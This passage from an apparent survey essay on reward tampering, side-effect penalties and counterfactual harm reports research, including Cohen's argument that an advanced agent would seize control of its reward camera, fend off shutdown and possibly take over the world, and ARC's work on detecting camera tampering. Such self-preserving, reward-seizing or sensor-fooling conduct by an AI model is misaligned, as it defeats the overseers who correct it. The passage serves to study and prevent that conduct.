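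| | Gauge | Lever | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a raised dial, valve open, arm unused | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a raised dial, arm holding it up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of right pressure, valve open, arm unused | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of right pressure, valve closed, arm holding the dial up | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance of right pressure, valve open, arm holding the dial up | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

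Tampering means changing a signal, or the process that produces it, without bringing about what the signal is meant to report. In the gauge and hidden-cause models, holding the dial up is tampering, and the designers see the dial always up while the pressure is right only half the time. In the lever model, the same movement sets the pressure, and the designers do slightly better than with the valve. An agent that wanted the right pressure and modelled the dial as a lever would also hold it up, so nobody can tell from the movement alone what the agent wants.

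This agent can at least work out what its reward depends on, because the dial and the pressure have disagreed one time in five and the reward has always matched the dial. But if a signal has never been wrong, the agent can't tell from its records whether its reward depends on the signal or on what the signal reports.

### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this ambiguity would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of its own reward. The argument mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment that assumes we have no difficulty measuring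 what we want.

A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. More experience under that condition can't tell the hypotheses apart, just as more button presses couldn't show whether the current ran through the relay.

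The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 at the time, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward is 1, which refutes the distal model. The agent now has reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera and to stop anyone from taking it away.

No version of this test could have shown the reward following the box instead of the camera, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera and so matches the camera whenever the two disagree. The designers can't correct the agent by sending a different reward, because that reward would also come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies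 them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. That hypothesis is more complicated, but it fits everything the agent has observed.

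The agent could also refute the camera hypothesis by cutting the wire behind the camera and sending its own number down it, but that only shifts the hypothesis from the camera to the wire. Further tests like this can only move the supposed source of reward closer to the agent's own memory, not back out to the box. The other interviewer asked why such a capable agent wouldn't simply overwrite the number in its memory and stop there. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so an agent that wanted high reward for a long time would have to secure the computer as well.

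### What the argument assumes

Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions about the agent and its situation.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each. To do well, it has to guess early on what scores points, and check.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
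3. It doesn't begin with an enormous bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward. For Cohen this probably means taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would rather it didn't succeed.

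The first four assumptions take the agent as far as the piece of paper. A rough calculation shows how they trade off against one another. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability p, earns an average reward r per step by improving the world, and has N steps left. Let the test cost one full step of reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent learns how to get 1 instead of r on each remaining step, so testing pays if

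p × (N − 1) × (1 − r) > r.

With r = 0.7 and p = 1/1000, testing is worthwhile once the agent has about 2,300 steps ahead of it. In Cohen's example of when testing isn't worthwhile, the agent cares about only five more rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other.

The catastrophe requires the last two assumptions. An agent that holds up a piece of paper in full view and can't defend it will lose its reward when somebody switches it off, so Cohen expects it to behave. If the agent can win, even tiny improvements in security are worth having. Cohen says it would choose actions that cut its chance of ever losing maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because its objective gives it no reason to stop.

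### Where the argument might fail

Cohen treats the third assumption as true of some agents and false of others. A chess program could in principle represent both the hypothesis that its reward comes from winning and the hypothesis that it comes from a computer on Earth that records a win. But the second hypothesis requires a model of Earth and the computer, which a chess program has no other use for, so the program would give it a negligible prior probability and never test it. An agent that works in the world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Designers might try to make the proximal model harder to represent, and Cohen would like research on whether this could work. The inequality suggests that it would be hard for a long-lived agent, since p has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to N.

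Methods that correct other mistaken goals don't obviously help here. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one during training. For example, a game character learns to run to the right because the star was always there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by training the agent on levels where the two goals require different actions, and assumes that the reward is reliable on those levels. With the box and the camera, the reward is wrong in the situations where the goals require different actions, so training in those situations would teach the agent to cover the camera.

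Limiting how far ahead the agent plans violates the fourth assumption, because a test then uses up a larger share of the rewards the agent cares about. It also makes a takeover hard to finish in time. Cohen finds it difficult to imagine disaster from an agent that cares only about the next hour. But he points out that such an agent might break the clock so that the hour never officially ends, and the risk then depends on how long it takes to break the clock. To make the fifth assumption false, he has proposed shutting the agent in with a human operator until the episode is over. He has also designed a pessimistic agent for which the second assumption fails.

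The ambiguity remains when an agent learns from human behaviour instead of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. It might infer that they were trying to bring about good things, or that they were trying to get human-like actions recorded on its machine, since everything it has seen them do had that result. Cohen thinks the agent might initially find the second explanation less plausible than the equivalent explanation for reward.

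A more basic objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen was asked about the researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward selects between policies during training and need not be anything the resulting system wants or represents. On this view, training is less like giving a dog treats than like breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, where none of the dogs need ever learn that selection is happening. Human evolution seems to be an example, since it selected for reproductive success and most people care about other things.

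Cohen has two replies. First, an agent that must work out its task as it goes, like the one that plays unfamiliar games, has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, whether or not anyone calls it reward. A physical process delivers that observation, and the agent can interfere with the process. Second, evolution optimises slowly and only on real lives, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can also test policies on imagined situations. Those situations could have included sperm banks before they existed, while people have not had time to evolve a response to them.

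The reply about unfamiliar tasks seems right, but it doesn't show that the observation will be the training reward. For example, Cohen describes a chatbot that might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as its whole goal, and would then have a reason to interfere with whatever picks up those words. The reply also doesn't cover a system that learned a fixed task in training and gets no information about its goal afterwards. Cohen agrees that a policy could do some narrow tasks well without such reasoning, though he doubts that these include the most valuable ones.

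### When tampering pays, and when a learner tampers anyway

Cohen's argument explains how an agent might discover that it can control its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result about an agent that already knows this. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent's sensors show. Ordinary actions affect the sensors only by changing the world, and earn at most some r < 1 per step on average. One further action, available in every state, makes the sensors show a reading that earns the maximum reward.

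Taking that action forever gives a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. Taking an ordinary action once and then doing as well as possible gives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive for any γ. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a similar proof, in which a "rewire" action fixes every future reward at a level above anything the agent could get legitimately.

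With the arm, the control room meets these conditions in all three models. Holding the dial up is worth 1 per step and working the valve is worth 0.7, so using the arm is worth 0.3 more. The lemma depends only on readings, so it applies equally to a push that improves the pressure and one that only falsifies the reading.

Much depends on the assumption that tampering yields the maximum reward on every step. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a reward function under which tampering yields very little. An agent in a small maze has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, which build up over time. Its reward on each step is the decrease in its total drive D, which is the sum of the squares of the needs. An extra action resets every need to zero.

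The earnings from relieving needs add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

since all the terms in the middle cancel. D is never negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive D₀, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets at most 0.75, however often it tampers. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two mazes and found that, in every one, some route to the goal earned more. The best route Metoyer found with tampering resets the needs once or twice and still reaches the goal.

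Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse. In one maze, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the reset action, but only 2 of 80 succeeded with it. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every run succeeded. The failed agents still chose actions almost at random, so it seems more likely that the easy reward distracted them from learning than that they deliberately sought it. Metoyer's result is therefore weak evidence that agents will seek control of their reward, but it shows that removing the incentive to abandon a task isn't always enough to get the task done.

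### Designs that remove the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to look for designs under which even a very capable agent would gain nothing by tampering. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The reward function is a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with it by, for example, rewriting the program or skewing the feedback that trains it. Input tampering, such as covering the camera, leaves the program alone but changes how its input depends on task-relevant features of the world. In the control room, rewiring the circuit that rewards a raised dial would be tampering with the reward function, and holding up a gauge would be input tampering.

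Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a grid where an agent should collect diamonds. The function wrongly rewards rocks at first, but the user corrects it if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and then collects everything.

One remedy is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_k is the current reward function, whereas an ordinary agent would use Θ_t, the function in place at time t. Because the agent judges every future by Θ_k, changing the function no longer makes the future look better. However, if the agent foresees that it will act on whatever function it has later, it has a reason to protect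 the current one, and in the grid it avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if it will always follow the current function. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles.

The guarantee depends on the reward function being private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's own actions, so the diagram has no other arrow from the function to the world. If others can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate, even if it judges the results by its current function. If nobody has ever altered the function while the agent was running, the records fit a diagram with this arrow just as well as one without it, so the designers have to know who can read the code.

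Another remedy is for the agent to treat feedback as evidence about an intended reward function that it can't change. Approval from a user who has been tricked is then just poor evidence about that function. This seems to answer Cohen, because the agent no longer treats the message as the goal, but it requires a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intended function, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from data, since it never observes the intended function, so the designers must supply it. Even then, the agent may seek more informative feedback by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user.

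A variant avoids specifying that rule by having the agent optimise the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent must then predict a counterfactual, and causal models that agree about every experiment can still disagree about counterfactuals. Everitt and colleagues require the mechanisms behind the user's feedback to be learnable and to work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases.

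A reward function could address input tampering by using the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest reading, and withholding reward whenever the agent had covered the camera. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and anyone who could write it might as well program the policy directly. A more practical function for the control room would have to either reward or penalize using the arm on the dial, and its author would have to know whether the dial was a gauge or a lever to choose between them.

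The reward function could instead take the agent's beliefs as input. An agent that has just pushed up a gauge's reading knows why it is high, so its belief about the pressure doesn't improve and neither does its reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a version of this agent has no incentive to corrupt its own predictive model, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs must represent the pressure. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the pressure only if some possible observation would reveal it.

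Even if all these conditions hold, the beliefs can rest on the wrong causal model. Suppose the dial is a gauge but the agent models it as a lever. After opening the valve and lifting the dial, the agent assigns a probability of 0.86 to the pressure being right, when the true probability is 0.7. It gets a high reward for this sincere mistake and may keep making it until it measures the pressure separately. Rewarding beliefs removes the motive for deception here, but the designers still get a false reading.

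When the signal is a person's approval, the person is part of the process too. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that people must see a system's behaviour to rate it, and that the behaviour may change their mood or preferences. The system may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on those preferences, as the recommender system may on its users' opinions. Giving the person a second AI system as an adviser may make manipulation harder, but the first system's behaviour can still affect its reward through the person, and now also through the adviser.

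### One prediction, two mechanisms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) approaches tampering through prediction instead of reward. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a machine-learning system that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. If people choose plans by their predicted pictures, and tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, they may end up choosing a plan that involves tampering.

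The predictor may predict consistent pictures because the cameras show a consistent world, as they do during training, or because someone has faked the pictures to be consistent. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether the difference between these cases inside the predictor is enough to detect tampering. ARC hopes that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, an efficient procedure can tell which one produced it in a given case. Someone using such a procedure could find the evidence in the predictor's workings and, unlike Cohen's agent, wouldn't have to intervene in the world.

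ARC's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a smaller than n and seeing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because no prime divides it twice and because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each of its prime factors) all divide 560. So the test can give the same result for a number that is prime and for one that passes because of a run of coincidences in its factors.

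People who know only the Fermat test might take "passes the test" to mean "is prime". If they ask a powerful search program for a prime with some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the program may well return a Carmichael number. In ARC's analogy, the test stands for the predictor, primes stand for plans that keep people happy, and Carmichael numbers stand for plans that make the cameras show smiling faces.

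The Rabin–Miller test can tell these numbers apart because it also checks smaller powers of a. For 561 and a = 2, the power 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1, while 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime.

ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. Even so, it gave only about a 20% chance that some version of the hope is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would cover every computation, including all of number theory, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. The primality example also shows that a good test can exist but be hard to find. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they had one that caught Carmichael numbers,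 and ARC saw no automatic way to get from the first test to the second.

If tampering can't be distinguished in this way, several other approaches also fail. Rewarding a system for honest answers about the diamond won't help if no efficient computation produces those answers, and neither will examining its internals. ARC considers three alternatives. Engineers could harden the sensors until tampering was more difficult than the real task, though ARC is uneasy about relying on defences against systems that are in effect trying to break them. They could harden the sensors just enough to prevent them from being fooled by accident, then try to detect plans that fool them on purpose. Or they could try to define what it means for a system to know that it is tampering, and check that the system understands its situation well enough for the definition to apply.

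Results since then have been mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested detectors meant to notice when a language model behaves differently from how it did in training. Some separated the cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. ARC has moved towards estimating a model's behaviour from its structure. *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that whatever one can estimate by running a model on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well from the way the model works. A researcher at ARC has since outlined a plan to track structure as training adds it to a model and use it to improve such estimates. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't obviously answer the question about tampering, because one can estimate how often a model's plans involve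 tampering by sampling them only if one can recognise tampering in the samples.

In the control room, even a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms would flag the arm in all three models, because the arm never raised the dial in the training data. The alarm is correct if the dial is a gauge, but if the dial is a lever, heeding the alarm lowers the chance of the right pressure from 0.86 to 0.7. Even if tampering always involves a distinct mechanism, as ARC hopes, a distinct mechanism may also be a new and better way of doing the job.

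## Side effects and harm under rival causal models

The designers in the control room reward the agent for a raised dial, so any effect its arm has on the pressure is a side effect. To measure a side effect, we compare what happens after an action with what would have happened under a baseline, such as leaving the dial alone. Only one of the two happens, so we need a causal model to predict the other. Under the gauge and hidden-cause models, holding the dial up while the valve is closed has no effect on the pressure, but under the lever model it raises the chance of the right pressure from 0.5 to 0.8.

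### Effects the agent has no use for

An agent that only wants a raised dial gains nothing from the right pressure, so using the arm gives it no instrumental control incentive on the pressure. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines impact incentives to cover such effects. The definition needs a baseline policy π′, a distance δ and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if, for every optimal policy π,

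E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c,

where W_π and W_π′ are the values W takes under the two policies when all the random factors are the same.

A graph admits an impact incentive on W if and only if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to some utility node. Without a path to a utility node, the baseline policy would itself be optimal. The two paths can be separate, whereas an instrumental control incentive requires a single path that runs through W to the utility. Suppose the arm is the agent's only decision. In the lever model, the arm moves the dial, and the dial affects both the reward and the pressure. That graph admits an impact incentive on the pressure but no instrumental control incentive. In the other two models, no path leads from the arm to the pressure, so neither incentive can arise.

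Even if we know that the dial is a lever, we may not know how large the impact is. Let the distance δ be 1 if the two policies lead to different pressures and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lever has one of the two faults that the gauge could have. If it sticks, the pressure is stuck at the right value a fifth of the time and at the wrong value another fifth. If it reverses, the pressure responds backwards a fifth of the time. Both levers give the right pressure with probability 0.8 when up and 0.2 when down. Left alone, the dial would be down half the time. Holding it up changes the pressure in 60% of those cases if the lever sticks and in all of them if it reverses, so the expected value of δ is 0.3 for the sticking lever and 0.5 for the reversing one.

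Carey acknowledges that experiments can't generally determine this distance, which compares two outcomes of the same case. He suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and needs only the distribution of W under each policy. It is about 0.19 for each lever (using natural logarithms) and zero for the gauge. But the divergence misses changes that cancel out across cases. For example, it would be zero for an action that spoiled the pressure on half of all days and repaired it on the other half.

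### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list every side effect can penalise the agent for changing its surroundings in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d(s; s′) from the reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state and β is the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

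d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all n states x. R(s; x) is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from s to x, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, R is the chance of ever reaching x.

Suppose the agent welds the dial in the down position to stop it rattling. For simplicity, assume that the only states are right and wrong pressure, the valve stays closed, and the agent has one more move. If the dial is a lever, the weld lowers the best chance of right pressure from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the best chance of wrong pressure at 0.8. The penalty is the average drop, (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. If the dial is a gauge, both chances are 0.5 with or without the weld, so the penalty is zero. The baseline term R(s′; x) also depends on the causal model, because it includes what the agent could do with an unwelded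 dial.

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in small grid environments. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating it would have made the starting state unreachable. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents took a vase off a belt to collect a reward for rescuing it, then put it back to break. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems, but it has to simulate what would happen next in each case to catch delayed effects. Doing nothing also isn't always a sensible comparison. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so spilling coffee in it would incur no penalty. The experiments used a perfect model of the environment to predict the results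 of doing nothing, so they don't show how the penalties behave when the model is wrong.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and replaces its reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

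Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary functions needn't resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one environment five were enough to prevent the side effect.

For a single step with the valve closed, three possible auxiliary rewards have the following expected values.

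| Auxiliary reward of 1 when... | Dial untouched, any model | Dial held up, gauge or hidden cause | Dial held up, lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dial is up | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| the pressure is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| the dial agrees with the pressure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The values for an untouched dial come from the records, so only Qᵢ(s, a) differs between the models. If the designers use the first two auxiliary rewards, the penalty is 0.5λ in the gauge model and 0.8λ in the lever model. Turner and colleagues use 0.67 as their default for λ. At that value, an agent that models the dial as a gauge scores 0.665 for holding it up and 0.5 for leaving it alone, so it tampers. An agent that models the dial as a lever scores only 0.464 for holding it up, which is less than 0.5, so it leaves the dial alone and misses out on the better pressure.

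This happens because the penalty counts improvements as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

The third auxiliary reward works much better. Used alone, it gives a penalty of 0.375λ if the dial is a gauge and none if it is a lever, so any λ above 4/3 stops the tampering but still allows the useful push. But the agent must calculate the penalty with the right causal model. If it models a gauge as a lever, it will calculate a penalty of zero and hold the dial up.

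*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions and adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This might compensate for a badly chosen weight or even a wrong model, but in the control room someone would have to measure the pressure independently to notice them.

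Penalising changes to a variable also gives the agent a reason to control it. Carey notes that a recommender system penalised for changes in users' opinions has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because it gains by keeping them near the baseline. If the designers object only to deliberate manipulation, he recommends an objective that ignores how the system's choices affect opinions, though opinions can then drift. He considers a penalty more suitable when the designers also want the system to prevent drift from other causes.

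### Harm that no experiment reveals

Experiments with the arm would determine every number in the table above, but not how often holding the dial up makes the pressure wrong when it would otherwise have been right. This never happens with a sticking lever, but it happens one time in ten with a reversing lever, because the dial would otherwise have been down half the time and the pressure would have been right in a fifth of those cases.

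Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as a loss of this kind. The expected harm of an action a, relative to a default action ā, is

E[max(0, U_ā − U_a)],

where U_a and U_ā are the utilities that the same person would get under the two actions. The expected benefit is E[max(0, U_a − U_ā)]. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept more harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit.

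The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Its harm is zero and its benefit is 0.3. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first treatment. The figures are the same as for the two levers, where holding the dial up also raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8.

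The disagreement can be larger than this. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of medical models that no trial can distinguish, and these can describe two treatments that each succeed half the time. If one treatment is the default, the expected harm of switching to the other is 0 in the model where nobody's outcome depends on the choice of treatment and 0.5 in the model where everybody's does.

The possible range of harm follows from the definition. Let p be the chance of success under the action, q the chance under the default, and h the share of cases that would succeed under the default but fail under the action. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, h is the expected harm, and the four kinds of case have these shares:

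| | Default would succeed | Default would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action would succeed | q − h | p − q + h |
| Action would fail | h | 1 − p − h |

No share can be negative, so

max(0, q − p) ≤ h ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

Any h in this range gives a valid table, so experiments that only measure p and q can't narrow the range. It is 0 to 0.5 for the two equally good treatments and 0 to 0.2 for the lever.

Ordinary records can sometimes narrow the range further. Holding up a dial that would have been up anyway presumably changes nothing, so it can only cause harm when the dial would have been down and the pressure right. In the records, this combination occurs one time in ten. The harm is therefore at most 0.1, which is the amount the reversing lever causes.

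### Inferring what an agent believes about harm and fairness

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an outsider can infer about an agent's causal model if that model correctly predicts the results of each of the agent's decisions. Two of their theorems concern whether the agent expects its decisions to be harmful or unfair.

For harm, they use the same definition as Richens and colleagues, with an outcome that is either 0 or 1. In Theorem 6, they state that the harm the agent expects lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). These bounds don't match the definition. If the decision and the default both always succeed, p and q are both 1, and the bounds make the harm exactly 1 although nobody is worse off. In the appendix, they correctly reduce harm to the probability that the default would succeed and the decision would fail, but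 then repeat the same bounds, which apply to the probability that both would succeed. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the range derived above. The mistake is easy to miss when p is one half, because the two formulas then agree.

The corrected theorem still supports the paper's claim that behaviour constrains beliefs about harm. If a decision succeeds 95% of the time, an agent that knows this can't expect its harm to exceed 0.05. But an outsider who sees two treatments each succeed half the time can't tell whether the agent believes that switching harms nobody or half of all patients.

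Their Theorem 5 concerns counterfactual fairness, which compares a person's outcome with what it would have been if they had belonged to a different group. For people in group z₀ and a decision d, the fairness gap is

E[Y if the group were z₁, given that it is z₀] − E[Y given that the group is z₀],

with d and the rest of the context fixed and Y between 0 and 1. The second term is observable. The first could be anything from 0 to 1, since the records contain no outcomes for people whose group somebody has changed. If a lender's approved applicants from z₀ have an average outcome of 0.7, the gap could be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

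The proof also shows what evidence is missing. If an experiment assigned everyone to z₁, the average outcome would combine people already in z₁, whose outcomes we know, with people from z₀. Subtracting the first group's contribution would give the missing term exactly, but few protected attributes allow such an experiment. Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, the effect of changing the attribute while holding all other variables fixed. Behaviour does narrow the range for that measure, though often not by much.

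### Whether harm should be counterfactual

Richens and colleagues argue that agents need a counterfactual notion of harm to behave safely. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice and finds a trade that would add $10 to her return with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade. If it is more than slightly risk-averse, it shrinks or cancels her investment instead, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return.

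They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The two levers suggest why. They produce the same outcomes equally often, so such an objective has to score them equally. But the theorem assumes the counterfactual definition of harm, so somebody who rejects that definition has no reason to be persuaded by it.

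Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out an alternative, interventionist harm, in which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can measure this directly. Neither of the two treatments that raise survival from 50% to 80% would count as harmful, unless doctors could identify a group of patients who did worse with the treatment than without it.

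They warn that if policy-makers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, more people will generally die. Richens and colleagues propose an objective that subtracts λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 4, the treatment that kills some patients scores 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and no treatment scores 0.5. An agent with this objective would withhold the treatment if no better one were available, and 30 more of every 100 patients would die. If the other treatment were available, the agent would choose it, and nobody would be worse off because of the extra caution.

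Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check whether a policy has reduced counterfactual harm, because no patient is ever both treated and untreated. This objection applies to the most practical result in *Counterfactual harm*, where Richens and colleagues calculate that a dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. Their estimate of harm comes from a model fitted to trial data, and it depends on the assumption that a patient's random factors stay the same at every dose. The trials can test how well the model predicts outcomes at each dose, but they can't test that assumption.

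Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied with an example that seemed to require counterfactuals. In a trial of a hypothetical drug, men who received it had a death rate 28 percentage points lower than men who didn't. Combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves shows that 21% of men would die with the drug and live without it. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud detect the same danger by asking which treatment each man would have chosen. The trial gives the death rate on the drug for all men, and the records give it for men who chose the drug, so subtraction gives it for men who would have declined. The drug raises the death rate by 70 points among men who would have declined it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would have chosen it. A doctor could therefore decide by asking the patient which treatment he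 would choose.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. As long as the trial and the records describe the same population, the data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply interventionist harm in at least one of the two groups. This answers Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual reasoning would detect the danger. It doesn't settle how to treat harm that the data neither establish nor rule out, as with the two treatments that each succeed half the time. An interventionist has no reason to prefer either treatment, but someone who cares about counterfactual harm has to decide how to treat a probability of harm that could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

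The objection about checking seems strong for patients but weaker for machines. An engineer can open the panel, see whether the lever sticks or reverses, and perhaps find a way to tell in advance what it will do. Whether it sticks or reverses matters even to someone who cares only about average results. A reversing lever does more harm if the agent always pushes it up, but an agent that knew in advance which way it would work could get the right pressure every time. With a sticking lever, no such knowledge would raise the chance of the right pressure above 0.8.

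## Predicting an agent whose causal model is unknown

Someone predicting an AI agent usually has to infer its causal model from what the agent does. They can seldom inspect the model directly, as an engineer can open a panel to see how a lever works.

Suppose the agent in the control room wants the right pressure, controls only the valve, and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for opening it. It opens the valve under all three dial models, so watching it doesn't show which model it uses. Then somebody wedges the dial up. An agent that models the dial as a gauge still expects 0.6 from opening the valve and 0.5 from leaving it closed, so it still opens the valve. An agent that models the dial as a lever expects 6/7 − 0.1 ≈ 0.76 from opening the valve and 0.8 from leaving it closed, so it leaves the valve closed.

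### Grounding

Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer in this position can predict. They assume that the agent has its own structural causal model and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in that model. The model needn't exist as a separate component inside the agent, as long as the agent behaves as if it had one. Another structural causal model describes the real world, and the two may differ.

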